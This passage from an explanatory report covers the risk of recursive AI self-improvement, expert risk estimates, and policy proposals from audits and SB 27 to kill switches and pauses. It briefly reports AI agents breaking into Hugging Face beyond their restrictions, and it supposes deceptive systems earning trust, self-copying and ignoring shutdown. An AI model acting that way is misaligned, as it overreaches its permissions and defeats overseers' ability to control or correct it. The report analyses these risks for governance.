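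In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about less extreme outcomes, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, which is less than the roughly $160 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of leading models.

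Several well-known researchers gave high estimates of the risk in 2026. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists a chance of more than 10 percent within a decade from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, and about 50 percent, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These figures cover different periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. People who speak publicly about extinction are also likely to be more worried than most.

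### The record since 2025

El Louadi tested Good and Bostrom's argument against events from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that the evidence supported none of its steps. No system had kept improving itself without people, and people had come up with every major advance. Progress had followed smooth trends while research spending rose. Known faults such as false statements and flattery looked to El Louadi like ordinary engineering problems and showed no sign of hostile goals.

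Since then, Anthropic's pace of improvement has probably doubled, AI agents have designed and run whole series of research experiments, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has broken sharply from its earlier trend. The Hugging Face breach also makes it harder to argue that AI systems show no strategic behaviour. But people still choose the research agenda, other causes could explain part of the acceleration, and nobody has shown that a leading model has a lasting goal of its own. El Louadi's conclusion is still correct for full recursive self-improvement.

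Some of the evidence was weak even in 2025. El Louadi calculated his smooth line for falling loss from the growth of computing power instead of measuring each model. His formula assumes smooth progress, so the line could not have shown a sudden acceleration. He also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose, but gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100 percent.

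Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is weak evidence about what happens once machines can do useful AI research, because for most of that time no machine could do any. El Louadi, however, thinks those years should make people more sceptical.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and people have to learn to use them and reorganise their work. Adoption is slower still in medicine and transport, because mistakes there can kill people.

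Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a system can do only what its permissions and equipment allow, however intelligent it is, so people can keep control through monitoring, restricted access and other ordinary safeguards even if they can't guarantee its goals. They doubt that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would ever gain enough power to turn the world into paper clips, because it would fail at smaller tasks first and nobody would trust it with a bigger one.

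This is a good argument against assuming that a laboratory breakthrough would immediately transform the world. It also suggests that gradual disempowerment would leave time to respond. But AI companies can adopt their own systems much faster than hospitals or factories can, and a software explosion could happen before most of the economy had changed. A deceptive system might also do smaller jobs well so that people would trust it with larger ones.

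The Hugging Face breach partly supports both sides. Ordinary restrictions failed to contain the agents, but people found out what had happened and could respond. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether people could still do so if the systems were much more capable.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), talk of extinction can benefit AI companies by making their products seem powerful, attracting investment, giving their executives influence over regulation and drawing attention away from problems such as copyright and surveillance. El Louadi adds that the largest companies can present themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly argue that speculation about the future distracts from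 current discrimination and threats to privacy and workers' rights.

The self-interest is real, but it doesn't explain all the warnings. Good, Turing and Vinge had no AI companies to promote. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a researcher quit Anthropic because the industry was not taking the stakes seriously. The AI company employees who signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked for tools that could slow their own industry, although they did not commit any company to using them.

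A warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. That benefit is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to gain, and to be suspicious of rules that would mainly keep out competitors.

El Louadi wants governments to concentrate on present harms, namely lost jobs and the power of a few companies. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, these are the early stages of a permanent loss of human control, so measures against them could reduce both present and future harms. Such measures would do much less against a system that escaped from a laboratory and acted before anyone could stop it.

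## Proposals to restrict or supervise self-improvement

Governments could make AI companies report how fast the self-improvement loop is running, limit how soon each new model may help build the next, or control the chips and electricity the loop needs. As of early December 2026, none of the US federal bills proposing such measures had become law, so companies were largely following their own rules.

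### Reporting how fast the loop is running

Outsiders can't tell whether the loop will speed up or fade, because most of the relevant data are inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report, among other things:

- how they divide research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers
- how much of the research AI does, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient
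- how much training runs and other slow steps hold up progress
- how people supervise AI in important research decisions, and what has gone wrong.

The first item would give economists real figures for estimating r, the returns to research effort, and for replacing Whitfill and Wu's assumption about how much computing goes to research. The third item could include generation times, which in Ord's analysis partly determine how far growth can accelerate. A steady fall in them would therefore be an early warning.

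A company might report selectively, so Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power stations. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

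In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause argues that voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow. The coalition wants mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress with a sponsor from each party, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to track how well AI can do AI research. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, evaluators could also request companies' estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. This power seems to apply only to companies that have testing agreements with the government, which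 would be a weakness if companies could decline to sign one.

Nobody has settled what to measure, either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one proposed federal framework relies on measures of recursive self-improvement and certified assessors, neither of which exist yet. It estimates that developing them will take several years. Until then, a company could report a figure that is accurate but uninformative, such as the amount of code its engineers merge.

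### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Some companies have said in advance how much research ability a model can have before it needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt development at the Critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

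Requiring the faster pace to be sustained guards against false alarms, but it could also delay the response. In the accelerating example from the earlier growth table (p = 1.33), the pace reaches five times its starting value after about 16 months and almost 20 times three months later. The company would only then be confirming the fivefold acceleration, unless it had already recognised the model as a superhuman researcher.

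In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set two levels of AI research capability. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Companies also judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Besides criticizing the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

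METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in the most important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. The review shows why outside checks are useful, but it was possible only because Anthropic shared non-public material.

### Limits on speed

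California's Senate Bill 27, introduced on 7 December, would slow the loop directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe its two main rules, which would start on 1 April 2027:

- **A cap on research computing.** The largest developers could use only a certain percentage of their computing power for developing leading models, including experiments and running AI researchers.
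- **A waiting period.** For some time after finishing a model, a developer could test it and sell access to it, but could not use it to automate research on leading models.

The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the waiting period. Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow research immediately and the waiting period to matter more once AI does most of the research.

The waiting period works by lengthening the generation time. In the earlier example with three-month rounds, speed grew 16-fold a year. Adding a three-month wait to each round would cut that to fourfold. In practice the wait would slow growth by less than this, because the company could keep working with its older models in the meantime.

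Both rules exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that limit can probably already outperform the older, larger models that would be available after a wait of several months. Whether they are right depends on how fast algorithms are improving. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model just under the limit could match one trained with ten times as much computation about 15 months earlier. At 60-fold a year, the highest of MIRI's estimates, the gap would be seven months. The exemption is therefore a serious loophole if efficiency is rising at close to the 60-fold rate, and would become one later if progress is slower.

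Independent checks of the companies' reports on their computing would also start late, in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless support the bill and think that, quite optimistically, it might gain a year or so. They advised one of its co-sponsors, so they are not neutral. They worry that the rules may come too late, because one of them thinks AI has an even chance of surpassing human AI researchers by May 2027.

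Congress could also block the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Pauses, and how anyone could check them

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a meaningful pause would need well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes.

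Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over three months needs about as much power as a traditional data centre, so an inspector couldn't identify it from its electricity use. The same chips can also serve customers one day and train a model the next. Countries have verified compliance with arms treaties before, but Anthropic says the verification systems took decades to build.

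The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Other critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thinks the company wants people to discuss a pause that it doesn't plan to take. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, complained that Anthropic was asking the government to save people from Anthropic.

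Later events partly support these critics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated was much weaker than one already in Congress. In November Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. However, he also proposed legal speed limits that would restrict his own company, to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

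A company can pause training without waiting for a treaty. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a pause may contain an immediate danger, but it does not slow competitors.

### Chips, data centres and power

Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres more easily than they can track an algorithm. Chan and colleagues suggest closer supervision of data centres that run automated AI research, and procedures for pausing particular research jobs in an emergency. They also suggest running some systems on isolated networks, so that a system can't copy itself elsewhere before people shut it down.

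The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Such a switch is useful only if people notice the danger in time and are willing to use it. Cutting the electricity to a site is cruder and works even if the software ignores instructions, but it would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

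Controls on new chips and power stations would quickly restrict the chip production loop. To slow the software loop, governments would have to limit how companies use the chips they already have, as SB 27's cap would.

Even that might only delay an explosion. In the growth equation for full automation, the stock of computing power affects the starting pace but not the exponent p. If nobody duplicates work (λ = 1), halving the computing power available for research would halve the pace, so an acceleration that would have taken 15 months would take 30. It would still happen if p were above 1. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips for experiments also held researchers back.

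Chip controls can also be evaded. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and that he said he had been unaware of any diversion.

### Bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals for regulating the leading models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

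Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, deals directly with self-improvement. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

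The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Anthropic kept improving its models about twice as fast as before, it would make about as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in three years.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. But self-improvement can happen inside a company before any release, so requiring this approval would not be enough to control it. The FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which relied on audits, risk assessments and incident reports. The original bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally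 joined Democrat Lori Trahan's revised version.

Other members of Congress want outright bans. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a government department for AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by the sponsors' account. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a similar ban, with criminal penalties, that would last until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

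A narrower ban would still have to define what it prohibits. Banning any AI that helps to build better AI would outlaw much of what the leading companies do now. If the ban covered only research done without any human work, a company could comply by having one person approve everything without reading it. The SAFE AI Act's requirement of "meaningful" oversight is better, provided that regulators test the oversight, for example by planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them.

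### International agreement

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee that self-building AI was bringing the world to a dangerous tipping point.

Governments could easily endorse that principle but disagree about what it requires. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with more modest measures, such as sharing incident reports, agreeing on early warning signs and running war games. The United States and China have already taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. These measures could reduce the risk that one country attacks because it fears another's intelligence explosion, but they would not slow the research.

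### Objections to slowing down

Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow research could abuse it, for instance by holding back every company except a favoured one. A government might also restrict private companies while continuing its own secret programme. Published rules, courts and independent auditors would make both abuses harder, but they might delay an emergency order.

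A country that slowed down alone might also lose its lead. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The argument is reasonable while China is behind and short of chips. But copying is only part of Chinese progress, so the gap would probably still narrow, and once it closed, Chinese companies would have no more advanced American work to copy.

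Companies that agree among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to restrict output together. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its members had to avoid competitive bidding to keep the public safe. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement.

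Delay could also lead to more deaths, since AI might bring medical cures years earlier. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. But reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. On these invented figures, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. The delay might not reduce the risk at all if people wasted the extra year, or if a less careful developer used it to take the lead.
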